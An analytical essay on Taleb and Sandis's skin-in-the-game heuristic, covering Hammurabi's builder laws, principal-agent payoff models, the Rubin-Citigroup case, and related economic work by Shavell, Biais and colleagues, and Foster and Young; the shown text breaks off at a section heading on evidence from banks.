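# Taleb and Sandis's "Skin in the Game" Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events

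## The paper, its rule and Hammurabi's builder

People with "skin in the game" have something of their own at stake. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2014) make this a rule of conduct, under which anyone who takes a risk that may harm others must stand to suffer some harm too. A fund manager who keeps a fifth of the profits but bears none of the losses has a strong interest in the fund, but no skin in the game in their sense. They offer the rule mainly as protection against large, rare losses that outsiders get no warning of, and direct it at people who collect the rewards of taking such risks while others bear the danger.

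Nassim Nicholas Taleb traded options before he began teaching at New York University and writing books about probability, including *The Black Swan* and *Antifragile*. Constantine Sandis, who was at Oxford Brookes University when the paper came out, is a philosopher of action. He studies what it is to do something and when a person is responsible for it.

Taleb (2013) argued for the rule in *Skin in the Game*, a talk at Stanford on 10 April 2013, calling it both a moral rule and a risk-management rule. The first joint draft, *Skin in the Game as a Required Heuristic for Acting Under Uncertainty* (Sandis and Taleb, 2013), followed on 25 July and was a piece of ethics with a mathematical appendix. Five days later, *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Sandis and Taleb, 2013) changed the title and emphasis, opening its abstract with a complaint about economic theory.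 The *Review of Behavioral Economics* published the paper in its first volume on 15 January 2014, with Taleb now listed first. By then the mathematics had moved from the appendix to the second of six sections, and the opening of the abstract had gained a sentence on exposure as a filter that removes bad risk takers.

### The vocabulary

When you hire an estate agent to sell your house, economists call you the principal, the person whose interests are at stake. The estate agent is the agent, who acts for you and usually knows more about the market than you do. One problem with such arrangements is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else would bear the loss. For example, people who have bought full insurance on a rental car may drive it less carefully.

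A tail event is a rare outcome at the extreme end of a probability distribution. Here it is usually a very large loss, such as a fire that burns a house down. A quantity is fat-tailed when a few extreme observations dominate its total or average. Wealth is fat-tailed. If the richest person alive joined a thousand other people in a hall, that one person would hold almost all the wealth in the room. Height is not fat-tailed, so adding the tallest person alive would barely change the average.

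Opacity means that even a careful observer cannot infer the true risk from past results. A house buyer can learn very little from thirty dry years about the risk of a flood that comes once in two hundred years. Optionality means having more to gain than to lose from chance. A shopper who can return a coat within a month has a small amount of optionality, and so does an employee whose bonus can be large or zero but never negative.

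Economists have studied principals and agents since the 1970s, and Taleb and Sandis do not claim to have discovered the problem. They argue that standard theory has not dealt with the combination of moral hazard, opacity and fat tails. Laziness eventually shows in an agent's results, but an agent who has taken on a risk of rare, enormous losses may show excellent results for years.

### What the rule requires

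The abstract says that "anyone involved in an action which can possibly generate harm for others", even if the harm is only probabilistic, "should be required to be exposed to some damage, regardless of context". Read literally, this covers nearly everybody, since drivers, cooks and parents all do things that may hurt someone. But much of ordinary life already meets the requirement. Drivers, for example, risk being hurt in any crash they cause.

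The paper does not specify how much damage counts as "some". In the Stanford talk, Taleb first asked that a trader who loses his clients' money run the same risk as they do, but a minute later he seemed to accept even small losses. In a later essay for general readers, *The Silver Rule of Acting Under Uncertainty*, Taleb and Sandis concede that the skin-in-the-game metaphor is "too crude and vague" to work as an enforceable norm. Their much stricter replacement forbids exposing others to a harm unless you expose yourself to a near equivalent of it. A bank director who forfeits a month's salary when the bank collapses has suffered some damage and so meets the 2014 rule, but he falls far short of the later one if the collapse cost thousands of people their savings.

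The rule also serves as a test of trust. Under it, a forecaster is worth listening to only if he loses when he is wrong, and a product is worth buying only from someone who uses it. The test is attractive because a listener doesn't have to judge the forecaster's model, intelligence or even honesty. He only has to find out what the forecaster owns. An analyst who recommends a share but holds none of it fails the test, however good the analysis.

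Taleb and Sandis call the rule a heuristic, a rule of thumb that needs little information, and distinguish it from regulation. A regulation needs a state to enforce it, but the heuristic, they argue, needs only two willing parties, one of whom makes the other's exposure a condition of doing business. That works for a buyer and a seller. It works less well for many of the people the abstract has in view, because the "others" whom a bank may harm include taxpayers who never dealt with the bank and so have no bargain to refuse. A private agreement is also somewhat at odds with something people "should be required" to do, since someone has to impose the requirement. The later essay in The Philosophers' Magazine drops the contrast with regulation and calls for both a taboo against rule-breakers and laws and regulations to penalise them. It also replaces the paper's "regardless of context" with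 an allowance for special circumstances, and puts the burden of proof on whoever claims one.

Taleb and Sandis call the heuristic "certainly necessary", though "perhaps not sufficient". If it is necessary, nothing protects people against hidden tail risk unless the person who takes the risk is exposed to it. Exposure alone may still fail to protect them, since a builder who stakes his life on a house can misjudge the soil. In the abstract, Taleb and Sandis conclude from "necessary" that the heuristic is "hence mandatory", which follows only if people have a duty to guard others against such losses. They would surely accept that duty, and most readers will too. The claim of necessity is bolder. One arrangement that controlled hidden risks well without exposing the people who take them would refute it. A disaster caused by people with plenty of exposure would not, because Taleb and Sandis concede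 that exposure may not be enough.

### The builder

Taleb and Sandis claim no originality for the rule. Economists overlooked it, they write, but the ancients did not, and their chief witness is Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon from 1792 to 1750 BCE and late in his reign issued a collection of 282 legal provisions, best known from a stone stele now in the Louvre. Five of these deal with bad building. Martha Roth, of the University of Chicago, made the standard English translation, and a university teaching sheet, *Exercise Codex Hammurabi §§ 1-25, 229-233*, reprints the passage. In outline:

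| Law | What the bad work leads to | What follows for the builder |
|---|---|---|
| 229 | The house collapses and kills the householder | He dies |
| 230 | The collapse kills the householder's son | His own son dies |
| 231 | The collapse kills the householder's slave | He hands over a slave of comparable value |
| 232 | The collapse destroys property | He replaces what was lost and rebuilds the house at his own expense |
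| 233 | A wall buckles because the house does not meet specifications | He makes the wall sound with his own silver |

Taleb called Hammurabi's rule "the best risk management rule" because the builder knows more about a house's hidden weaknesses than anyone who inspects it. A builder who wants to save money will do so in the foundations, where the client cannot see the weakness. An inspector can look for it, but the builder has had every opportunity to hide it. Taleb grants that the builder may not know much about the risk in absolute terms, and very likely the builder could not put a probability on the collapse. But he knows where he cut corners, which is more than the inspector knows. If a ruler cannot get that knowledge from the builder, the next best thing is to make him bear the consequences of a collapse.

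Taleb's retelling leaves out a condition in the Babylonian law. In the talk, the architect is punished if the house collapses. Under law 229, the builder is put to death if he "does not make his work sound" and the house then falls and kills someone, and law 232 gives the unsound work as the reason he must rebuild. On a natural reading, a builder whose good house comes down in an earthquake is not liable. This condition makes the law fairer than the heuristic but less automatic, because somebody has to decide whether the work was bad. That is easier to judge after a collapse than in an inspection, because rubble hides less than a finished wall.

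Law 230 is awkward for the heuristic because it puts the builder's son to death for the death of the owner's son, though the builder's son laid no bricks and decided nothing. One can say in its defence that the father is exposed to the same kind of loss he inflicted. But then the child's life counts only as something the father can lose. From the child's side, the law does what the heuristic is meant to prevent, since one person takes the risk and the gain while another suffers the harm. The same difficulty arises with the paper's own remedy for careless votes in favour of war, discussed below, which also reaches the voter's family.

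Taleb and Sandis hold that the penalty can be money rather than the builder's execution, and they draw support from the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law. There (Bava Kamma 84a) the rabbis argue that the biblical "eye for eye" cannot be literal. If a blind man puts out somebody's eye, a literal rule has nothing to take from him, and he may go on blinding people with impunity. They conclude that the verse must mean compensation. The argument matters for the heuristic because it allows what a person risks to differ in kind from the harm they may cause. A surgeon, for example, can risk a licence, an income and a reputation rather than bodily injury.

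The rabbis were interpreting Exodus some two thousand years after Hammurabi, and there is better evidence for Babylon itself. Démare-Lafont (2024), in *Law in the Ancient Near East*, reports that although the law collections usually list bodily punishments, the injured party could reduce or cancel the sanction, or convert it into a payment. The historian Amanda Podany, quoted by Kiger (2022) in *How the Code of Hammurabi Influenced Modern Legal Systems*, goes further and says that most punishments in Hammurabi's time "were actually fines, no matter what the laws said". So Taleb and Sandis are probably right that the builder's death was not the only possible outcome. But this weakens their example, which owes much of its force to the idea of a builder who knows he will die if the house collapses and kills its owner.

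### Did anyone apply it?

Taleb and Sandis write that the ancients "implemented" such rules, but historians have argued for decades over whether Hammurabi's provisions were law in that sense. The word "code" is a modern addition. Vincent Scheil, who published the stele in 1902, chose it in his enthusiasm, perhaps thinking of the Napoleonic Code. Démare-Lafont points out that the text is not exhaustive or systematic enough to be called one. Podany, again in Kiger's article, adds that surviving court records contain no sign that judges consulted the text.

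One school takes this to mean that the provisions were never meant to bind a court. Johnson (2022), in *Review of the laws of Hammurabi*, describes the version Pamela Barmash defends in her 2020 book. She argues that the scribes who wrote the laws had learned a stock of typical cases at school and made new ones by changing one detail at a time, to record what they thought was just. The builder laws look very much like such a series: the householder dies, then his son, then his slave, and then goods are destroyed. Johnson thinks Barmash is too quick to rule out real verdicts as a source for some provisions. He also stresses that the legal standing of the collection is still much debated, and that a number of European specialists take the opposite view.

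Démare-Lafont, one of those specialists, treats Hammurabi's laws as something between a statute book and a school exercise. She argues that most disputes went to local judges who followed unwritten custom, and that the king's rules applied when a litigant felt wronged by the local judgment and appealed. She reads the epilogue of the stele, where Hammurabi invites "any wronged man who has a lawsuit" to come and hear the text, as describing such appeals. On this view, law 229 had legal force, but as a fallback. It is unclear whether any builder was executed under it. Records of criminal trials are rare, in her view perhaps because the parties tended to settle privately.

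Even if the sceptics are right, the builder's law shows that educated Babylonians, around 1750 BCE, thought it just for a man to bear a loss matched to the one his bad work had caused. This supports Taleb and Sandis's claim that the intuition is old. It does not show that the rule was "implemented", let alone that it made houses safer, which would require some idea of how often houses fell down with and without it. Mesopotamian jurists wrote down cases and solutions but left no theory behind, so the point about the builder's hidden knowledge comes from Taleb and Sandis. The words fit equally well with a plainer reading, that the builder killed someone by shoddy work and should be punished for it. The heuristic can survive these objections, since an argument about incentives does not depend on Babylonian precedent. But calling the rule "the best risk management rule" is a claim about how well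 it worked, and nobody has the figures to support that.

### Five targets, and some exemptions

The paper names five groups who, in the authors' view, put others at risk without sharing it.

Politicians who make mistakes in a large centralised state can hide behind the bureaucracy, but in a small town they have to face people who know who was responsible. The paper therefore proposes smaller and more local government. Corporate managers hold what amounts to a free option, because they owe nothing after a bad year, so Taleb and Sandis want them to hand back past bonuses or even incur negative ones. Economists and financial modellers suffer no penalty when a faulty model ruins the people who relied on it. Forecasters seldom suffer from their errors either, and their forecasts do harm because people take bigger risks when given a number. Taleb and Sandis advise ignoring a forecaster's predictions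 and looking at what he has done with his own money. For those who advocate war, they endorse a proposal by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that anyone who votes for a war should face the draft or have family members who face it. As under law 230, a child may suffer for a parent's decision.

Only some of these remedies, such as those for managers and forecasters, would give people skin in the game. Moersch (2014), in *The Skin in the Game Heuristic for Protection against Tail Events*, a digest of the paper for investment professionals, gives the paper's reasoning that economists should not teach practitioners at all, since no mechanism exists to make economists bear the consequences of their errors. It is hard to see how a simple contract between willing parties could produce such a ban, given that plenty of practitioners are willing to be taught. Smaller government may be a sensible way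 to keep errors small and visible, but it also differs from making the person who errs bear the consequences.

Taleb and Sandis say people should use what they sell when they have occasion to use it. A cook should eat his own food, and a mechanic who services helicopters should be ready to fly in them. (In the Stanford talk, Taleb repeated a reader's story, which is hearsay, about a Brazilian operator that sent its engineers up for half an hour each month and had fewer crashes.) But a barber need not cut his own hair, and the maker of a cancer drug need not take it while healthy.

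The more important qualification is that Taleb and Sandis count loss of reputation as exposure, provided that it costs the person future earnings. Reputation disciplines people only where others can see the harm and trace it to the person who caused it, so this qualification doesn't automatically exempt politicians because they can lose elections, or forecasters because they have names to protect. The later essay in The Philosophers' Magazine uses surgeons as an example. A surgeon repeats the same operations, so a bad one builds up a visible record of failures, and the profession has had a long time to reach a tolerable balance between harm done and harm prevented. A one-off decision leaves no such record, and a small sample of decisions may not be enough to show how risky they were. Someone who risks a rare and very large loss can therefore look better than more careful colleagues for a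 long time, and build a reputation on a risk that should have damaged it.

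## How an agent profits from hidden tail risk

In the paper's second section, Taleb and Sandis calculate how much such a person can expect to earn. They imagine an agent who manages money for a principal and keeps a fixed share of each period's gain. If a period ends in a loss, he pays nothing towards it, but the principal dismisses him and his income from the job stops. The principal cannot see the risks the agent takes and judges him only by results.

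### The payoff model

Call the agent's share g, the chance of a good period F, and the average gain in a good period E. The agent collects his first payment only if the first period is good, which has probability F. To collect the second he needs two good periods in a row, with probability F², and so on. His expected pay is therefore

g × E × (F + F² + F³ + …)

Over a long horizon, the sum in brackets approaches F/(1 − F), which is also the average number of good periods before the first loss. The agent can therefore expect to earn about g × E × F/(1 − F), a formula that does not include the size of the loss.

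Suppose the agent keeps 20% of gains and can choose between two strategies.

| | Frequent small losses | Rare large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in a good period | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a good period | 60% | 95% |
| Loss in a bad period | 5 | 300 |
| Average result per period | +4 | −5.5 |
| Average number of good periods before the first loss | 1.5 | 19 |
| Agent's expected pay | 3 | 38 |
| Principal's expected total, after that pay and the first loss | +7 | −148 |

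The agent earns almost thirteen times as much from the strategy that ruins his client as from the sound one. If the rare loss were 3,000 instead of 300, his expected earnings would still be 38. The client is also unlikely to find out soon, because the ruinous strategy has a 60% chance of producing ten good periods in a row, compared with less than 1% for the sound one.

Much of the agent's advantage comes from the rule that a single loss ends his job. If the principal never dismissed him, he would earn 1.2 per period from the sound strategy and 1.9 from the ruinous one, a much smaller difference. Dismissal punishes a loss of 5 as much as a loss of 300, so it rewards the agent for making losses rarer, even if they become far larger. This is awkward for the paper, which counts lost future earnings as skin in the game. By that standard the agent in the model already has some, because dismissal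 ends his income. He lacks a penalty that grows with the harm, and the abstract's requirement of "some damage" does not include one.

If the agent had to bear a fifth of the losses and kept a fifth of the gains, his expected payoff would be 2 from the sound strategy and −22 from the ruinous one, so he would prefer the sound one, as his client does. But he would then owe 60 when the large loss came, and he might not be able to pay it.

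Taleb and Sandis slightly overstate their result when they write that the agent's expected pay depends on negative skewness (frequent small gains and rare large losses) and not on the overall average. His pay also rises with E, so he would prefer bigger gains at the same odds. They are right that he has no reason to care how far the average falls, as long as the fall comes entirely from the size of the losses.

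### Growth after success

The calculation so far keeps the sum under management constant. In practice a good record attracts money and promotion, so the sum tends to be largest when the loss arrives. The paper's example is IndyMac, an American mortgage lender that took on more and more risk as long as no losses appeared, then failed in the subprime crisis.

Taleb and Sandis let the fund grow at a constant rate r, so that by period i it is e^(ri) times its original size. They tabulate a multiplier, which is the agent's expected pay divided by g × E. Their printed figures fit a horizon of 20 periods but contain a mistake. For each possible run of good periods, their formula multiplies the length of the run by the fund's size when the loss comes, as if the agent had earned every bonus on the fund at its final, largest size. It also leaves out the runs that survive all 20 periods. The recalculated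 rows below, which are not in the paper, add up F^i × e^(ri) over the 20 periods, so that each bonus depends on the fund's size at the time.

| Multiplier | F = 0.6 | F = 0.7 | F = 0.8 | F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, as printed | 1.5 | 2.32 | 3.72 | 5.47 |
| No growth, recalculated | 1.5 | 2.33 | 3.95 | 7.91 |
| r = 0.3, as printed | 11.09 | 38.15 | 147.57 | 445.59 |
| r = 0.3, recalculated | 4.2 | 11.6 | 49.4 | 272 |

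Without growth the printed figures are too low, because the only error is the missing runs. With fast growth they are much too high. At F = 0.9, growth raises the agent's pay about 34 times, where the printed table implies 81. But the direction of the result survives, and the incentive to make losses rare is actually stronger after the correction. At r = 0.3, an agent who raises the chance of a good period from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies his pay by about 65, compared with 40 in the printed version. (A rate of 0.3 is very fast, since it means the fund grows by 35% every period.)

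### Why the record looks good

A client who knew each strategy's true average would choose the sound one. But the average is hard to see from skewed results. With the ruinous strategy above, 95% of periods turn out better than the true average of −5.5.

Fat tails make the risk easier to hide. Taleb and Sandis consider losses that follow a power law, in which the tail exponent sets how common extreme losses are. A lower exponent means fatter tails. At an exponent of 1.15, which they associate with the "eighty-twenty" rule, over 90% of observations are better than the true average. (Their printed formula omits an exponent and gives only 87%, but the correct formula gives 90.4%, which matches their text.) Suppose an insurer faces such losses, with a minimum of 1 per period, and charges a premium of 5 per period. It profits in 84% of periods but loses about 2.7 per period on average.

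The effect is weaker when the tails are thinner. For a lognormal distribution, Taleb and Sandis put the share of observations that beat the average at 69% or 84%, depending on how widely the results spread. The effect holds for the shapes that matter here, but some negatively skewed distributions are exceptions, although Taleb and Sandis write as if there were none. They note that the economist John Kay named this kind of bet a "Taleb distribution" in the *Financial Times* in 2003.

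Fund managers can produce such records deliberately. A manager can sell options on shares he owns. This earns him a steady fee and makes a profit more likely in any given month, but he gives up the largest gains and still bears nearly all of the losses. A fund company can also close its failed funds and advertise the survivors. Taleb and Sandis mention both practices and trace the problem to clients who judge managers by how often they make money rather than how much.

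Forecasters have the same incentive if their reputation depends on how often they are right. Someone who predicts every period that the ruinous strategy will make money is right 95% of the time, but anyone who invests on his advice loses an average of 5.5 per period, and a trader who takes the other side gains that amount despite usually being wrong. Scoring the forecaster on the accuracy of his probabilities partly helps, because he will then report a 5% chance of loss, but his score still doesn't depend on whether the loss is 5 or 300. If he held the position himself, as Taleb and Sandis advise, the size of the loss would matter to him too. This works well for price forecasts, but it is harder to see what position an epidemiologist should hold.

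### The Bob Rubin trade

Taleb now calls this pattern the "Bob Rubin trade", after a former US Treasury secretary, but the phrase does not occur in the 2014 paper. In *Rethinking Robert Rubin* (2012), a *Bloomberg Businessweek* profile, Cohan quotes Taleb on a "Bob Rubin Problem", by which he meant the mixing of Wall Street's interests with the public trust. That is mainly a complaint about bankers in government, but in a passage reproduced in *Nassim Taleb on Bob Rubin (Bloomberg)*, Taleb also said that Rubin had made $120 million from a "technically insolvent" bank and that taxpayers were now paying for it. Taleb admitted that he did not know Rubin and disliked him largely as a symbol.

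"The Bob Rubin Trade" then became a heading in the prologue to Taleb's 2018 book *Skin in the Game*. By this time it meant collecting visible gains for years while others bear a rare, large loss. In Taleb's account, as Silvester reports it in the book review *A forthright polemic on life and business*, Rubin took more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the crisis. When the bank failed, the taxpayer had to rescue it, and Rubin blamed uncertainty.

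Rubin joined Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, in 1999 after leaving the Treasury, and chaired its board's executive committee as the crisis approached. Gandel (2016), in *Robert Rubin Was Targeted for DOJ Investigation by Financial Crisis Commission*, cites an estimate that he made $126 million there in nearly ten years. *Citigroup* (2014), a law review case study, reports that the bank wrote down more than $130 billion between mid-2007 and the end of 2009.

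The public rescue also happened, but it did not cost taxpayers what Taleb's version suggests. SIGTARP's official audit, *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), reports that the government put in $25 billion of capital in October 2008 and promised another $20 billion in November, along with a guarantee on a pool of assets worth about $301 billion. In return it received shares, and it made a profit of more than $12 billion. Taleb was therefore wrong about this rescue when he told Solman (2018), in *Why our financial decision-makers need skin in the game*, that the taxpayer "only has a downside". The auditors still concluded that the rescue had encouraged risky behaviour, because it showed that the government would shield the people who took the risks. The better version of Taleb's complaint is that taxpayers carried a very large risk they had not agreed to, even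 though they profited in the end.

Rubin's pay does not match the model closely. Future of Capitalism's *Rubin and the Regulators* (2010) reports that the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put it to him that he earned a $1 million salary and a $14 million "guaranteed bonus" each year. A guaranteed bonus does not expose the recipient to losses, but because it is not a share of gains, it also gives him little reason to hide risks in order to earn more.

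The bank's risks fit the model much better than the pay does. In written questions to Rubin, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) asked why Citigroup had told the public in October 2007 that its subprime exposure was $13 billion when its directors had seen a figure of $55 billion. Most of the difference was senior slices of mortgage debt that looked extremely safe and "liquidity puts", promises to buy securities back from investors if nobody else will fund them. Such a promise costs the bank nothing in ordinary times but a great deal in a crisis. The commission later voted to refer Rubin and others to the Justice Department over what the bank had told investors. Gandel reports that the commission's general counsel called this "not a recommendation for prosecution", and that the government never brought a case against Rubin.

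Rubin has said that he neither ran these positions nor knew about them in time. He testified that his agreement with Citigroup gave him "no management of personnel or operations", as quoted in The Rational Walk's *Robert Rubin* (2010). Salon's *Rubin says he learned late of Citi's risky bets* (2010) reports that he testified to learning of the risky holdings late. According to Gandel, the commission's staff concluded that he knew the extent of the exposure by 9 September 2007, five weeks before the bank gave the public the lower figure. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the former chief executive, Charles Prince, told the commission that Rubin had no responsibility at all for what happened. "Nobody was prepared for this," Rubin had said in a 2008 interview quoted by Naked Capitalism (2008). Taleb could accept that sentence as a description of tail risk, but he rejects it as an excuse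 because he thinks the difficulty of foreseeing such losses is the reason to make people share them.

Sellers (2009), in *Power Point*, describes mounting damage to Rubin's reputation as he left the bank, and RealClearMarkets' *The Passion of Robert Rubin* (2009) said his legacy might never recover. Part of his pay came in stock, so he will also have lost money on any shares he still held when the price collapsed. His earnings are much better documented than his losses, and it is unclear how far his own wealth fell with the bank's. Taleb infers from the record that Rubin profited from risks he passed to others. The record shows very high pay and no penalty on the scale of the damage, but it does not show that he chose the risks or knew how large they were while the bank was taking them on. The heuristic applies either way, because Taleb and Sandis aim it at "voluntary and involuntary risk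 hiding". But the word "trade" suggests a deliberate bet, and there is little evidence that Rubin made one.

### What economists had already modelled

Taleb and Sandis say that the literature on risk and contracts had dealt amply with cases where one side knows more than the other, but not with opacity. They concede that Bengt Holmström came close in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). In models like his, the principal sees the result of the agent's work but not the effort behind it, so he ties pay to results. This gives the agent a reason to work but also exposes him to some bad luck. Both sides still know how effort changes the odds of each result.

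Taleb and Sandis do not cite a closer precedent, *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (2010), in which Biais, Mariotti and colleagues model an agent whose unseen effort makes large, infrequent losses less likely. Their examples include the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas refinery and banks' losses in the financial crisis. They start from the problem that the damage often exceeds everything the manager owns, and sometimes everything the firm owns, so the law cannot make them pay for all of it. The agent in the worked example would face the same difficulty with a bill for 60. Biais and colleagues credit the legal scholar Steven Shavell with showing in the 1980s that people who cannot pay for the full harm take too little care.

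Their solution gives an agent who starts with no money skin in the game by putting his future pay at risk. He begins on probation and receives nothing. As long as no loss occurs, the value of the pay the principal has promised him rises, and he starts to draw a wage once it reaches a threshold. A loss cuts that value sharply and sends him back to probation. If losses continue, he soon has little left to forfeit and the threat deters him less, so the principal shrinks the business to reduce his temptation to neglect safety.

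The contract usefully differs from the arrangement in Taleb and Sandis's model in two ways. Biais and colleagues point out that careful agents have accidents too, so the principal shouldn't end the relationship after every loss. They also let the business expand after a long clean record, the pattern that made IndyMac so dangerous. In their model this is safe because, unlike at IndyMac, the business can grow only once the agent has built up a large claim on future pay, which he would lose in an accident.

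Moral hazard combined with rare, very large losses had therefore been studied before 2014, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young had already analysed how a fund manager can pass off hidden risk as skill (discussed below). The paper's treatment of unknowable odds has a better claim to novelty. To write their contract, Biais and colleagues need to know how often losses occur with and without proper care, which no principal can estimate from twenty years without a large loss. Taleb and Sandis offer a rule that works without those frequencies, but they do not solve the harder problem of how much exposure to demand when nobody knows the odds. Their formula takes F as given, and opacity enters only through the assumption that the principal judges by past results.

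Taleb and Sandis also claim to be new in arguing that exposure filters out dangerous risk takers as well as deterring them. They want to remove people who take bad risks, including those who mean no harm. The model of Biais and colleagues resembles this in that the principal shrinks the business after repeated losses. But that model contains only one agent, with skills nobody else has, and the principal shrinks the business to keep him careful, not to replace him with someone better. Taleb and Sandis's mathematics gives little indication of how well filtering would work. In their payoff model the principal already removes the agent after his first loss, and by then the client has lost the 300.

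## Whether exposure deters or removes bad risk takers

Dismissing an agent after a disaster may protect his next client, though it does not help the one he has just ruined. Taleb and Sandis expect exposure to losses to protect later clients too, because people who run bad risks will sooner or later suffer from one and drop out. This filter effect is different from deterrence, in which people choose to run less risk because they expect to share the loss. In a footnote, Taleb and Sandis say that deterrence works quickly on "crooks of randomness", who hide risks on purpose, while filtering works slowly on people fooled by randomness, since no penalty will make them avoid a risk they do not see.

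### The bad driver

Taleb and Sandis use driving as an example of a filter. A bad driver is in the same crash as the people he endangers, so he eventually "exits the system" and stops killing others. The abstract describes this as an absorbing state, which in probability theory is a state that a process cannot leave. Death is an absorbing state, and for many purposes so is bankruptcy. When a manager has no skin in the game, only the client can end up in such a state, and the manager who ruined him finds another client.

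Exposure to losses removes bad risk takers only if the losses are bad enough to end their careers. The "some damage" mentioned in the paper's abstract may not be that bad. A banker who can pay a fine out of next year's bonus, for example, can stay in the job.

Filtering also takes time, and it takes longest for the rarest disasters. Suppose equal numbers of dangerous and safe people enter a profession each year. The safe ones never cause a disaster, while the dangerous ones have the same chance of causing one every year and leave after their first. Anyone who hasn't caused a disaster retires after 30 years.

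| Yearly chance of disaster | Dangerous people who meet one within 30 years | Dangerous people's share of the profession |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 24% |
| 1% | 26% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 3% | almost 50% |

At a yearly chance of 1%, about three-quarters of the dangerous people retire with a clean record, and the filter lowers their share of the profession only from 50% to 46%. It also removes each person only after a disaster. The filter works tolerably well on the roads because crashes are common and many of them are small. Tail losses are rare and large, so protection against them has to come mostly from deterrence.

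### A person can lose only what he has

Suppose someone with $10 million owns a business that has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm to society is $10 million a year, but his own expected loss is $100,000, even if a court takes everything he owns. If he cares only about averages, an extra $150,000 a year in profit makes the risk worth taking. Most people fear ruin more than that, so they would want a larger profit before taking the risk, but it would have to be about a hundred times the $100,000 expected loss to match the expected harm.

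Lawyers call a person who cannot pay for the damage he has done "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly as he would a $30,000 one, so he takes up dangerous activities too readily and takes too little care over them. In Shavell's model, a person who must pay for any harm he causes takes more care the richer he is, and below a certain level of wealth he takes none.

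People have a stronger reason to take care if the law punishes only carelessness. Suppose the man with $10 million can halve the risk by spending $80,000 a year on a precaution. If he is liable for every accident, the precaution saves him only $50,000 a year in expected losses, so he will not buy it. If he is liable only when he is careless, it saves him the full $100,000, so he will. Hammurabi's law has this advantage over the heuristic because it punished the builder only for unsound work. But a court can apply such a rule only if it can tell what proper care would have been, and opacity makes that difficult.

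Shavell's remedies face the same difficulty. The state can make people insure themselves against the harm they may do, so that they pay its full expected cost through the premium. This works if the insurer can see how careful they are. Otherwise, a fully insured person in the model takes no care, since he has nothing to lose. The state can also require a minimum level of wealth, but this shuts out people who could have paid for the average harm but not the worst case. Prison gives people more to lose than their money, as the death penalty did for the builder, though Shavell notes that it is expensive for society.

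To deter a person who weighs only averages, exposure must threaten him with a loss that, weighted by the probability of the disaster, exceeds his gain from running the risk. "Some" damage is enough when that gain is small, but even total ruin may not be enough when the harm is many times what anyone owns.

### The hedge fund of Oz

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, raise a different problem, which would remain even if every penalty could be collected. They imagine a man called Oz who has no investment skill and starts a hedge fund with $100 million, promising to beat government bonds by 10 percentage points a year. He picks an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He sells 111 options on it at their fair price of $100,000 each. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if the event happens. The sales bring the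 fund to about $111 million, enough to pay every buyer, and he puts it all in Treasury bills at 4%.

Nine times out of ten, the options expire worthless and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. Otherwise, Oz pays out $111 million and his investors keep only the interest. He charges the customary 2% of the fund and 20% of any return above the benchmark, so he can expect to earn more than $19 million over five years. The fund has a 59% chance of lasting those five years without a crash, in which case nobody need ever discover the risk he took. If it crashes, he can open another under a new name.

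A smaller fraud lasts longer. To fake an extra 3% a year, a manager needs a fair bet that he wins about 97% of the time, which gives him a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 55% chance of lasting twenty.

Taleb and Sandis say that hedge fund managers "should be maximally invested in their funds". Foster and Young argue that this would not keep Oz out, because he could cancel his stake with private bets against the fund. Even if a rule stopped him, his stake would be in a fair bet, which costs him nothing on average, and he would still collect fees on everyone else's money. They calculate that, whatever the size of the stake, an unskilled manager who fakes 3% a year for ten years can expect to finish with 74% of the wealth of a manager who really earns it.

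A penalty for poor results can't keep out unskilled managers without also keeping out skilled ones. The manager has to put the penalty money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the fund closes, because otherwise he may not be able to pay. Suppose he must set aside $10 million, and a skilled manager could have earned an extra 25% on it over the life of the fund. The skilled manager gives up $2.5 million by leaving the money in escrow, so he will run the fund only for a fee above that amount. An unskilled manager has an 80% chance of faking the same 25%. He has a 20% chance of losing the $10 million, an average cost of $2 million, and an 80% chance of collecting the fee, so he too comes out ahead only if the fee is above $2.5 million. The two thresholds are equal for any penalty and any level of skill.

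This proof assumes that managers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average outcomes, that they can sell options at a fair price, and that investors see only returns. Risk neutrality matters most, because if Oz had his life savings in the fund, he would have a 41% chance of losing nearly all of them within five years, and many people would refuse that risk. Foster and Young reply that caution changes how large an excess return a manager will fake, but not the conclusion. Exposure can still reduce the risk to clients, though, because they are less likely to lose everything when the manager fakes a smaller excess return.

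Because the price is fair, Oz's investors lose nothing on average before fees, though they pay for skill he doesn't have and carry a risk they never agreed to. In Taleb and Sandis's payoff model, the ruinous strategy loses money on average, and a manager with his own savings in it would lose along with his clients. Foster and Young's result therefore weakens the case for exposure as a way of telling good managers from bad ones much more than it weakens the case for exposure as a deterrent against destroying value.

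*Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps?* (Chondrogiannis, Freeman and Vivian, 2023) supports the view that exposure deters excessive risk taking. It simulates a manager who divides a client's money between shares and a safe asset, in a market that sometimes crashes. If her bonus can never be negative, she may invest as if there were no crashes, especially if she expects to stay only a few years. The conflict of interest largely disappears when clients can claw back past fees after very poor results. Although this manager can take too much risk, she cannot use options to manufacture a track record as Oz does.

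Foster and Young's remedy is to let investors see what the manager is doing. In the published version of their paper, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming "unless accompanied by transparency in managers' positions and strategies". Anyone who saw Oz's 111 options would quickly understand his fund. Cleverer schemes are harder to understand, and in the working paper Foster and Young call it "an extremely challenging problem" to design a measure of risk that a manager cannot get around with derivatives.

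### Evidence from banks

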